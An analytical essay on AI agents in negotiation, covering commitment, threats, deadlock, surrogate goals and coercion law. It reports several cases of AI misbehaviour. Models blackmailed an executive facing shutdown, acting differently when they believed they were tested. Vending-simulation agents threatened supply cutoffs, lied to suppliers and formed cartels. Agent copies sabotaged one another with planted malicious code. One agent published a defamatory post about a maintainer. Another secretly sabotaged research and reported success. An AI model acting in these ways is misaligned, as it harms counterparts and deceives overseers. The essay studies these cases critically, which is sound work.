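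The experiment also gave both agents the patience figures as established facts about the game, so neither had to convince the other that it was patient, as a real seller would. On a marketplace, a seller's agent can write "the seller is in no hurry" as easily as "I am not authorised to go lower", whether or not either is true. A prompt to be patient can still keep the seller's agent from conceding, but it gives a buyer's agent that doubts the claim little reason to concede first.

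## When AI agents make threats

The agents in these bargaining trials could do nothing worse to a stubborn counterpart than walk away. Other experiments gave models ways to do damage, and some models used them. How much the bicycle seller can learn from such a case depends partly on whether the experimenters asked for threats, built a situation in which a threat was the obvious move, or left the model to think of one unprompted. It also depends on whether the model made a threat at all. In several well-known incidents, the model did harm without first making a demand, so the counterpart had nothing to concede.

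### Blackmail in a scenario built for it

In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. The messages showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but the scenario gave them the secret, the deadline and few other options. The rates therefore show how these models behaved under unusual pressure, not in ordinary bargaining. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (55.1% of runs) than when it wrote that it was probably in a test (6.5%). Low blackmail rates in newer models would be hard to interpret, because the scenario has been public since 2025 and the models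 may recognise it. The executive was fictional, so the experiment couldn't show whether the threat would have worked.

### Cutting off a dependent competitor

Commercial simulations are closer to ordinary bargaining. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, several models run competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. Andon Labs tells them that only the most profitable agents will keep operating and the rest will be shut down.

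In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the model, tested by Andon Labs, turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then began "threatening supply cutoff to dictate its pricing". Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 did anything similar. Anthropic expected the final version of Mythos Preview to behave at least modestly better than the one tested. Anthropic does not say in the card whether the competitor gave in.

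This was coercion if the competitor had lost its old suppliers or let its stock run down, because a cutoff would then leave it worse off than if it had never bought from the model. If the competitor could return to its old suppliers at once, a cutoff would only put it back where it started, and the model was bargaining hard.

The threat was fairly credible without any commitment. Cutting off the competitor would cost the model some wholesale income, but customers who found the competitor's machine empty might use the model's machine instead. Each model also had instructions to maximise its profits relative to its rivals', which made reducing a rival's profits worthwhile in itself.

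In the bicycle example, posting the false accusations costs the seller 10 and the buyer 50, so a seller whose goal is to come out ahead of the buyer is 40 ahead after posting. That seller would rather post than sell for less than 270, the price at which a sale also puts them 40 ahead. An owner who only wants a good price but tells an agent to beat the other side may accidentally make the agent's threats credible.

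Later Claude models did not change steadily in one direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors, and that testers found none of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct seen in those models. Opus 4.8 also performed worse in the simulation, but the models differ in too many ways to show that good behaviour was the cause.

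The next model, Fable 5, returned to the old tactics. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model planned to supply a competitor wholesale while "locking him into a dependent relationship", and it told a supplier about a cheaper distributor that did not exist. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The wholesale plan resembles Mythos Preview's, but Andon Labs describes only a plan to control the competitor's prices, not an actual threat.

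Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, also started wholesaling without being instructed to. TechFeed reports that it offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is an inducement, since a rival who declines is no worse off than before.

Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Breaking truces could undermine its threats as well as its promises. A competitor told "Match my prices or I cut off your supplies" has no reason to comply if it expects to be cut off either way.

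In these simulations, the clearest case of pressure changing a counterpart's behaviour involved a lie rather than a threat. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it also bought from competitors, and received a 40% price cut. The supplier was simulated, and a real one that could check its own order book might have been harder to fool. Claude World also quotes the benchmark's instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the bank balance, which is a stronger instruction than most owners would put in writing.

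### Agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an unprompted conflict between three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy was told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times per model for four hours each.

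All the models soon treated the other agents' interference as deliberate. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and others when all three agreed to stop. The agents often apologised, cleaned up their code and asked for a human to step in.

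Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while those with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. However, in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others and later reversed this. The agents in each run were copies of the same model, which may have made agreement easier than it would be between agents from rival companies.

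The behavior in this experiment was mostly sabotage without threats. An agent that can revoke its rivals' access doesn't need a credible threat, because the lockout works whether or not the rivals would have given way. A seller's agent on an online marketplace normally can't lock out a buyer's agent, so the experiment is a better guide to agents that share a computer system than to agents that haggle.

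The truces are more relevant to negotiation. In several runs the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between their versions of the program, and the losers handed over the whole project. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents abandoned their own users' orders to keep their word to the other agents. A user who wanted a firm negotiator would have been dismayed, even though ending the fight was probably sensible.

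### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent outside any experiment did something close to what the bicycle seller threatens. It had submitted a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, and the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison 2026, *12th February 2026*). In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

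Shambaugh saw the case as a warning about agents that carry out blackmail. But the agent published its attack without first threatening to, so accepting the code afterward could not have prevented the harm. The post might still work as a threat to the next maintainer, who now knows what the agent does after a rejection. It didn't get Shambaugh to accept the code, and he responded with a series of public posts.

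The agent's anonymous owner came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, and the owner switched between models from different companies. The Decoder also reports that the owner has apologised to Shambaugh and claims not to have ordered the post or read it before publication.

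If this is true, the attack is the best example here of a model choosing to do harm without being placed in a scenario designed to tempt it. But an owner has an obvious reason to deny ordering a defamatory post, and general instructions to stand up for itself could have encouraged the agent to attack, even if they never mentioned attacking anyone. The agent also ran on more than one model, so it is hard to tell which company's model was responsible.

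The incident does show how easy it has become to do this kind of harm. An agent can write false accusations in minutes while its owner does something else, and an owner who stays anonymous runs less risk of a lawsuit. If the bicycle seller would lose only 1 by posting, instead of 10, even a mild grudge could be enough to make them carry out the threat, so the buyer has more reason to take it seriously.

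### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Single incidents can't show how often models carry out their threats or how often others believe them. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, came closer to measuring this with 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Every turn, each model declared what it intended to do and how it would respond to its opponent. It then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to nuclear war, which did not have to match its declaration. Because the game required these statements, it cannot show whether models would make threats unprompted.

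Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. This figure may overstate the threats' effect, because Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. Opponents de-escalated about as often (25% of the time) after moves at the nuclear level, which included alerts and warnings as well as strikes.

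| Model | Conditional threats | Action matched declaration | Action fell short of declaration | Opponents rated its resolve highly credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 241 | 75.3% | 14.8% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 71.7% | 10.5% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 50.0% | 25.8% | 26% |

The middle columns cover all declarations, including peaceful ones, so they only roughly show how often the models carried out threats. In the remaining cases the model went further than it had declared. Claude's actions matched its declarations 84% of the time at the lower levels of escalation. Once it reached the nuclear options, it went beyond its declarations in 60% to 70% of cases, and its opponents never learned to expect this.

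GPT-5.2 had the best credibility rating but benefited little from it in games without a deadline. Its opponents predicted that it would hold back, as it usually did, so they escalated, and it lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it otherwise faced certain defeat, and it won six out of eight. Twice, Gemini dismissed its nuclear warnings as bluffs and then lost to a nuclear attack. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, but the simulation's random accidents turned it into all-out war.

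Following through on threats made little difference to opponents' immediate responses. Opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's, even though GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats. However, Claude made only 34 threats, so its true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

The rules of the game also discouraged giving in. The side that escalated further each turn gained territory, and in the scenarios, a leader who showed weakness could lose allies or even the regime. Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne concludes that models earned credibility through action rather than warnings, but this was partly a result of the scoring, because a threat to destroy cities earned no more territory than a threat against military forces until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A buyer deciding whether to pay another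 20 for a bicycle faces much less pressure not to concede.

### Whether a reluctance to harm makes threats hollow

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 held back because of its training, in which human raters reward harmless answers, though outsiders can't confirm this. If so, such training could weaken a model's threats by making its counterpart doubt that the model will carry them out.

In the bicycle sale, let *c* be the chance that the agent posts the accusations if its owner doesn't stop it, and *r* the chance that the owner does stop it. The buyer expects to lose 50*c*(1 − *r*) by refusing, so the threat can raise the price above 300 by at most that amount. If *c* is 0.1 and the owner never intervenes, the threat adds at most 5. If *r* is 0.7 instead, it adds at most 1.50. Hard bargaining doesn't lose credibility in the same way, because such training is unlikely to treat refusing to sell a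 bicycle as harm.

A model that is reluctant to carry out a threat may not tell its owner that the threat is empty. Anthropic found transcripts of models secretly sabotaging AI research that they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro put zeros in place of the data that an experiment depended on, let the run appear to succeed and disclosed this only when asked directly. An agent ordered to post false accusations could likewise report that it had posted them when it hadn't.

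But a counterpart would be unwise to rely on a model's reluctance to make threats. GPT-5.2 became less restrained under a deadline, and Opus 4.8's better conduct did not carry over to Fable 5. A buyer usually can't tell which model the seller's agent runs on or what the agent has been told about winning.

The seller could also leave the decision to ordinary software that publishes the accusations at midnight unless the payment arrives, while the language model only negotiates. The model's training would then affect what it writes to the buyer, but not whether the posts appear. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when automated systems back them, because humans have less control. A timer that the seller cannot stop has this advantage, but a language model mostly lacks it because the model might refuse or its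 owner might call it off.

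## What happens when both sides send agents that will not yield

A seller whose agent cannot go below 280 gets that price only if the buyer is still free to pay it. If the buyer's agent cannot go above 220, the two agents refuse each other's offers and there is no sale. This is more likely when commitments are easy to make, because both sides can then make one.

### Deadlock between committed bargainers

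Crawford (1982) modelled this problem with two bargainers who announce their demands at the same time, after which each learns privately how much it would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible and neither backs down, there is no deal. Dutta (2011) summarises the result in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. Deals can fail, and when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure. This is surprising, because commitments that rarely hold seem fairly harmless.

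A simpler game, in which two owners divide 100, helps explain this. Each owner sends either a soft agent or a hard one. A soft agent splits the 100 evenly with another soft agent but accepts a hard agent's demand. A hard agent demands *h*, which is more than 50, and never accepts less.

| | Other agent is soft | Other agent is hard |
|---|---|---|
| A soft agent gets | 50 | 100 − *h* |
| A hard agent gets | *h* | 0 |

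The best answer to a soft agent is a hard one, and the best answer to a hard agent is a soft one. If both owners knew which of them would be hard, the deal would always go through. Two strangers trading a bicycle have no such understanding. In the mixed equilibrium, each sends a hard agent with a probability *p* that leaves the other indifferent between the two kinds:

*h*(1 − *p*) = 50(1 − *p*) + (100 − *h*)*p*, so *p* = *h*/50 − 1.

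| Hard demand | Seller's and buyer's prices | Chance that each agent is hard | Chance of no deal | Average gain for each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 260 and 240 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| 80 | 280 and 220 | 0.6 | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 290 and 210 | 0.8 | 64% | 18 |

If neither owner could commit, each would get 50. The ability to commit makes both worse off, and the larger the hard demand, the more they lose.

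These figures assume that both owners judge the odds correctly. With a demand of 80, a hard agent is the better choice if an owner thinks the chance of meeting another hard agent is below 0.6. If both owners slightly underestimate that chance, both send hard agents and the deal fails every time.

Suppose that both owners can try to commit to 80, but each attempt holds only with probability *q*, and otherwise the agent is willing to yield. An owner always gains by trying if the other owner does not try, and still gains if the other does, as long as *q* is below 0.6. Below that threshold, both owners therefore try, and the deal fails with probability *q*². If owners override their agents 70% of the time, *q* is 0.3, so 9% of deals fail and each owner gets 45.5 on average. Overrides make deadlock rarer, but owners still have a reason to attempt a commitment.

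### The race to commit first

An owner who commits first, and makes sure the other side knows it, avoids this gamble, because the other owner then does better to send a soft agent and take 20 than to send a hard one and get nothing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AIs will therefore commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully about what to commit to. If two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but calculate fairness slightly differently, they could end up in a fight that neither wanted.

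It is also hard for either side to establish that it committed first. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research group, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Verification takes time, so each discovers the other's commitment only after making its own. A clause that cancels the demand if the two clash would prevent the deadlock. But an opponent who knew about the clause could demand more, so each AI has a reason to leave it out.

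One objection to the worry is that nobody has to yield to whoever commits first. A buyer could accept a demand for 80 just under 62.5% of the time. The seller would then expect slightly less than 50 from the demand and have no reason to commit to it. But this policy deters the seller only if the seller knows about it before committing, so it still matters who moves first. The policy also causes some deals to fail when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the buyer thinks 250 is fair and the seller has sincerely committed to 260, the buyer would refuse about one time in six.

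*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an AI can resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposed solution might work, but only to stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster. Committing without simulating the other side is also risky, because two sides that both do it can lock in incompatible demands.

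Kokotajlo described the post as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and it concerns AIs that can rewrite themselves. Most agents that now haggle on marketplaces have owners who can step in, so the worry applies less to them. When neither side yields, the usual result is a lost sale.

### Giving threats a harmless target

If some clashes are unavoidable, surrogate goals may make them less harmful. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the owner values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

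Suppose the bicycle seller threatens to post the false accusations unless the buyer pays 320. Posting them would cost the seller 10 and the buyer 50. Before the negotiation, the buyer could have told their agent to treat the seller burning 10 of the seller's own money exactly as it would treat the accusations. If the buyer did so, the seller can threaten to burn 10 instead.

| Ending | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain if the threat is accusations | Buyer's gain if the threat is burning money |
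|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays 320 | 120 | −20 | −20 |
| The agent refuses and the seller carries out the threat | −10 | −50 | 0 |

The surrogate goal doesn't make the buyer's agent tougher, and it saves the buyer money only when the seller carries out a threat. Its attraction is that the seller loses nothing by accepting it. By contrast, a buyer who committed never to give in to threats would take away the seller's chance of getting 320, so the seller would have reason to resist the commitment or commit first.

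But a seller who neither loses nor gains by switching threats might still threaten the real target, as Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. The buyer could make the agent less likely to give in to real threats, but this could backfire if the seller doesn't understand the arrangement and makes a real threat anyway. DiGiovanni suggests making the substitute slightly cheaper for the threatener. For example, the buyer's agent might respond to the burning of 9 as it would to accusations that cost the seller 10.

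This requires knowing what the accusations would cost the seller. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information of this kind as a key obstacle. If the accusations would cost 5, the seller will prefer them to burning 9. If they would cost 30, burning 9 is much cheaper, so the seller may make threats that would otherwise not be worthwhile. The seller also has to believe that the buyer's agent has the surrogate goal. A private seller who has never heard of surrogate goals is unlikely to think of burning banknotes.

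The substitute may also invite more threats because it may be more credible than the real threat. A language model that is reluctant to post false accusations may still be willing to burn 10 of its owner's money. The substitute threat could then add up to 50 to the price, even if the real one would have added only 5. DiGiovanni's version requires the buyer's agent to respond equally to *equally credible* threats, so it would not correct for this difference. To correct for it, the buyer's agent would have to discount the substitute threat according to how likely this particular seller was to carry out the real one.

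### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing a real threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers wanted a model to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it had given in to the real threat.

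Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, produced the closest match. A three-step method came a close second:

1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the message in a separate conversation, replacing this with the corresponding real threat.
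3. In another new conversation, the model answers the rewritten message.

The conversation in the third step contains no sign that the threat was harmless, so the model has no reason to dismiss it.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for example, campaign against an artwork that involves burning banknotes. In 1,216 other scenarios where the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

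The experiment shows that a model can treat two threats alike, at least when it can only give in or refuse. It does not show that a threatener would switch from the real threat to the substitute, because it did not include one. The baseline was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers rewrote the prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old by late 2026.

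### New instructions for both agents

A surrogate goal protects one side, while *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies how two principals could protect themselves together. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to both agents' instructions that is certain to leave each principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played.

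In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both representatives demand it and have armies to back them, the countries go to war. The countries can instead tell their representatives not to bring armies, but to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war.

| Who demands the desert | Original payoffs | Payoffs the new instructions tell the representatives to use | What the countries really get |
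|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should demand the desert just as often. Whenever they would have started a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. The countries don't have to estimate the chance of war or agree on who deserves the desert. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, because a country that kept its army could invade a country without one and gain 5.

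The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful for a language model, which may notice that the supposed war is harmless. Simply prompting models to adopt a surrogate goal has produced poor results, which is a reason to take this doubt seriously.

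People who bargain for themselves can't give themselves false payoffs, so the real payoffs must keep their original pattern. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose selling an outsider a financial claim tied to the outcome. In the hard-and-soft game with a demand of 80, the two owners could agree that after a deadlock the bicycle still changes hands, but the outsider collects the whole gain of 100. Deadlock happens 36% of the time, so the claim is worth 36, and the outsider could pay each owner 18 in advance. The owners still get nothing more from a deadlock, so their reasons to be hard or soft stay the same, but each owner's average gain rises from 32 to 50.

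Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such schemes can work in almost any game except those where the total gain is always the same. Payments between the players also made improvements much more common in their randomly generated games. In the bicycle version, the owners could take the outsider's money and secretly agree to send soft agents, so the outsider would need some way to rule this out.

### Programs that can renegotiate

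Programs that read each other's code can build the improvement into their own rules. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

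A renegotiation program keeps its original demand but adds a fallback. It checks whether the other program also has a fallback, then works out what their original demands would produce. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they act on their original demands. Here, both could propose the third slot. If the other program has no fallback, a renegotiation program bargains as it would have without its own.

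If the two programs propose different improvements, the principals have a new bargaining problem in place of the old one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé address part of this problem by letting each program list a set of acceptable outcomes. Under certain assumptions, each principal is willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least the worst payoff it could get from any efficient deal, which is 1 in the meeting example.

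In the bicycle sale, the worst efficient price leaves one side with a gain of 0, the same as a failed sale, so the guarantee doesn't help when two hard bargainers deadlock. The guarantee is useful against coercion, where refusing could otherwise leave the buyer at −50.

The result also assumes that a program's willingness to renegotiate won't lead the other side to bargain harder against it. DiGiovanni's agenda acknowledges that the published algorithm needs reworking, because the algorithm offers the fallback even to programs that have become more aggressive.

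In the paper, both sides choose their programs independently, which leaves out the race to commit. DiGiovanni's June 2026 model of AI bargaining includes that race by dividing events into two phases. In the first phase, each AI can bind itself partly or fully, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. The second phase begins once each AI knows which program the other has chosen. The programs then state their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails.

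Partial commitments are the most useful part of the model for avoiding deadlock. An AI could commit early to a surrogate goal or a fallback and wait to choose its actual demand until it knows more. The model does not assume that the two sides will reach an equilibrium, so even very capable AIs can end up with incompatible demands. The model is qualitative and does not estimate how often this would happen. It also leaves out reputation and private information, both of which matter a great deal to a retailer with thousands of suppliers.

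### Whether a cheaper deadlock leads to harsher demands

All of these remedies make a clash less damaging, which may tempt people to risk one. Suppose the marketplace tosses a coin when two hard agents deadlock over the bicycle. Heads means a sale at 250 and tails means no sale, so a deadlock now gives each owner 25 on average instead of nothing.

| Rule after a deadlock | How owners choose their agents | Chance that each agent is hard | Average gain for each owner |
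|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | As in the mixed equilibrium | 0.6 | 32 |
| Coin toss | As if there were no coin toss | 0.6 | 41 |
| Coin toss | Taking the coin toss into account | 1 | 25 |

If the owners ignore the coin toss when they choose their agents, both gain from it. If they take it into account, a hard agent is always the better choice, because it gets 80 instead of 50 against a soft agent and 25 instead of 20 against a hard one. Both owners then send hard agents and end up worse off than if the marketplace had offered no coin toss.

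DiGiovanni's agenda treats this as a central problem and describes two conditions that might prevent it. The weaker condition requires that an agent's demand not depend on whether its counterpart has joined the scheme. The stricter one requires the demand to be what the agent would have chosen if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60 from everyone, but would have demanded 50 without the scheme, meets only the weaker condition. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

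An agent that receives its surrogate goal before choosing its own demand still has something to lose from a clash, so it has a reason to be moderate. But most owners of today's agents set the demand themselves, and a seller who types 280 instead of 250 after reading about the coin toss undoes the benefit.

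## What a negotiating agent should be trained to do and refuse

A seller who tells an agent to ask for 280 sets the demand, but the company that trained the model has already influenced what the agent will do to get it. The company trains the model towards an alignment target, which is its description of the behaviour it wants. For a negotiating agent, that target has to specify how far the agent should go in serving its principal when doing so harms the counterpart.

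Four candidates differ in how they treat the counterpart:

- Under full loyalty, the agent does anything for its principal that the law allows.
- Under professional loyalty, it serves only its principal but doesn't lie or coerce, roughly as a lawyer should.
- Under weighted concern, it counts the counterpart's gains and losses at some fraction of its principal's.
- Under a fairness rule, it offers and accepts only a fixed division, such as an even split.

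### The case for and against each target

Full loyalty is easiest to defend when the principal is the weaker side. A tenant who sends an agent to argue with a large landlord doesn't want it to worry about the landlord's profits. Adults can decide for themselves how hard to press, and the law already forbids fraud and blackmail. But the law relies heavily on people restraining themselves. Few people sue over a lie about a second-hand bicycle. Human go-betweens often refuse unethical orders that would never reach a court, as they did in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, but fully loyal agents would carry them out.

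Professional loyalty preserves most of what people want from a representative. The agent can open high, keep secrets and refuse to concede. Counterparts can also believe what it tells them, which helps honest principals. A seller who really has a rival offer of 240 gains little by mentioning it if every agent invents such offers. However, a profession involves more than rules, since lawyers must also pass exams, can lose their licences and often face another lawyer. An AI agent has no disciplinary board to hear complaints about it, and it may be negotiating with a pensioner on a phone.

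Weighted concern changes less than it seems to. An agent that gives the buyer's gains a weight of *w* values a bicycle sale at price *p* at

(*p* − 200) + *w*(300 − *p*).

With a *w* of 0.5, a sale at 280 is worth 90 to the agent and a sale at 250 is worth 75. The agent still prefers 280 if the buyer is certain to pay, because moving money from buyer to seller counts as a gain at any weight below 1. But losing the sale matters more to the agent than to a selfish seller, so it should ask 280 only if more than 83% of buyers would pay it (75 divided by 90), compared with 62.5% for a selfish seller.

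An agent can show such consideration at little loss to its owner. In Anthropic's Project Swap, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to the stronger Opus brought a gain six times as large. Some cooperative agents knowingly took a book their owner had ranked lower so that nobody was left without one, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report. An owner might be happy with that at an office book swap but furious about it in a salary negotiation. An agent that cares about the counterpart also gives the counterpart a reason to exaggerate their hardship.

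Two agents that follow a fairness rule and split the surplus evenly would settle on 250 without haggling, and neither owner could gain by seeming stubborn. But the agents have to know the surplus, and each side can misstate what the bicycle is worth to them. A buyer who values it at 300 but claims 220 would get it for 210. An even split can also be plainly unjust. If a shop owes a customer 300 for a television that never arrived, splitting the 300 takes 150 from the customer.

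Professional loyalty seems the best default of the four. It lets owners demand a lot, and its two prohibitions apply even when nobody knows the size of the surplus. The ban on coercion is the harder of the two to define.

### Where hard bargaining ends

Any test for coercion must compare the counterpart's position with a baseline. Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) used the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves someone worse off than this baseline, and an offer if accepting it leaves them better off. "Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and the two can differ. In Nozick's example, a passer-by in a boat will take a drowning swimmer ashore only for $10,000. This is an offer if the baseline is drowning alone, but a threat to let the swimmer drown if the baseline is the rescue that morality requires.

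Wertheimer (1987), in a book also called *Coercion*, argued for a moral baseline. He considered a proposal coercive if it would make someone worse off than they have a right to be and leaves them no reasonable alternative to giving in. The working definition used so far has a simpler baseline, in which the two parties never deal with each other. The two baselines give the same answer in the bicycle example but different answers in some other cases.

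| Proposal | Worse off than without any dealings? | Worse off than the counterpart has a right to be? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 280 or don't get the bicycle | No | No |
| Pay 280 or I will post false accusations | Yes | Yes |
| Refund my faulty television or I will sue | Yes | No |
| Pay triple for the only dialysis part or go without | No | Disputed |
| Match my prices or I will stop supplying you | Yes, if the buyer now depends on the supplies | Depends on the contract |

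Courts face the same problem in cases of economic duress, a doctrine that lets someone escape a contract they signed under illegitimate pressure. In *Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989), a carrier refused to deliver a small importer's baskets to Woolworths unless the importer paid more than they had agreed. The importer could not find another carrier in time, and an English court refused to enforce the higher price. The original contract set the baseline because it gave the importer a right to delivery at the old rate.

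*Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines* (2021) had the opposite outcome. The airline lawfully gave notice to end its contract with a travel agency that depended on its tickets, and offered a new one only if the agency dropped its claims for unpaid commission. The UK Supreme Court upheld the deal because, although the pressure was severe, the airline was entitled to end the contract and had not made its demand in bad faith.

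Under blackmail law, a threat to do something legal can still be a crime. England's Theft Act 1968 treats a demand with menaces as blackmail unless the person making it believes that they have reasonable grounds for the demand and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. Posting an honest bad review is legal, and so is asking a restaurant for £500, but "£500 or I post the review" would probably fail both parts of this test.

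But lawful pressure over reviews is not always extortion. In *Levitt v. Yelp* (2014), small businesses accused the review site Yelp of manipulating their reviews to make them buy advertising. A US federal appeals court called the alleged conduct "at most, hard bargaining", because the businesses had no prior right to have Yelp display favourable reviews. Someone who thinks a review site owes businesses a neutral ranking would judge the conduct against that baseline and call it extortion.

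An agent can handle most of these disputes without settling which baseline is philosophically correct. It can go ahead if its action would leave the counterpart no worse off under either baseline, and refuse if the action would leave the counterpart worse off under both. If the baselines give different answers, it can ask its principal and limit itself to steps that a neutral party will review, such as a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator. A customer with a faulty television loses little under this rule, and the agent can't decide by itself that a shop deserves punishment.

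### Rules for lawyers and traders

Lawyers already work under a version of professional loyalty. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct prohibit them from knowingly making "a false statement of material fact or law to a third person" (Rule 4.1) and from using means with "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay, or burden a third person" (Rule 4.4). Neither rule requires lawyers to seek a fair split.

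The official commentary on the first rule says that people in a negotiation do not ordinarily take estimates of value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. A lawyer may therefore get away with saying "my client won't take less than 280" when the client would take 220. Inventing a rival buyer is different, because a rival offer is a fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had made up a competing offer for the premises.

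European consumer law goes further when a business deals with a consumer. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice. Courts must consider persistence, abusive language, obstacles to exercising contractual rights and "any threat to take any action that cannot legally be taken". The directive also bans telling consumers that the trader's livelihood depends on the sale. A shop's agent that pleads desperation, the tactic that worked well against GPT-4, could therefore break the law. The directive would not cover a private bicycle seller's agent, because the seller is not a trader.

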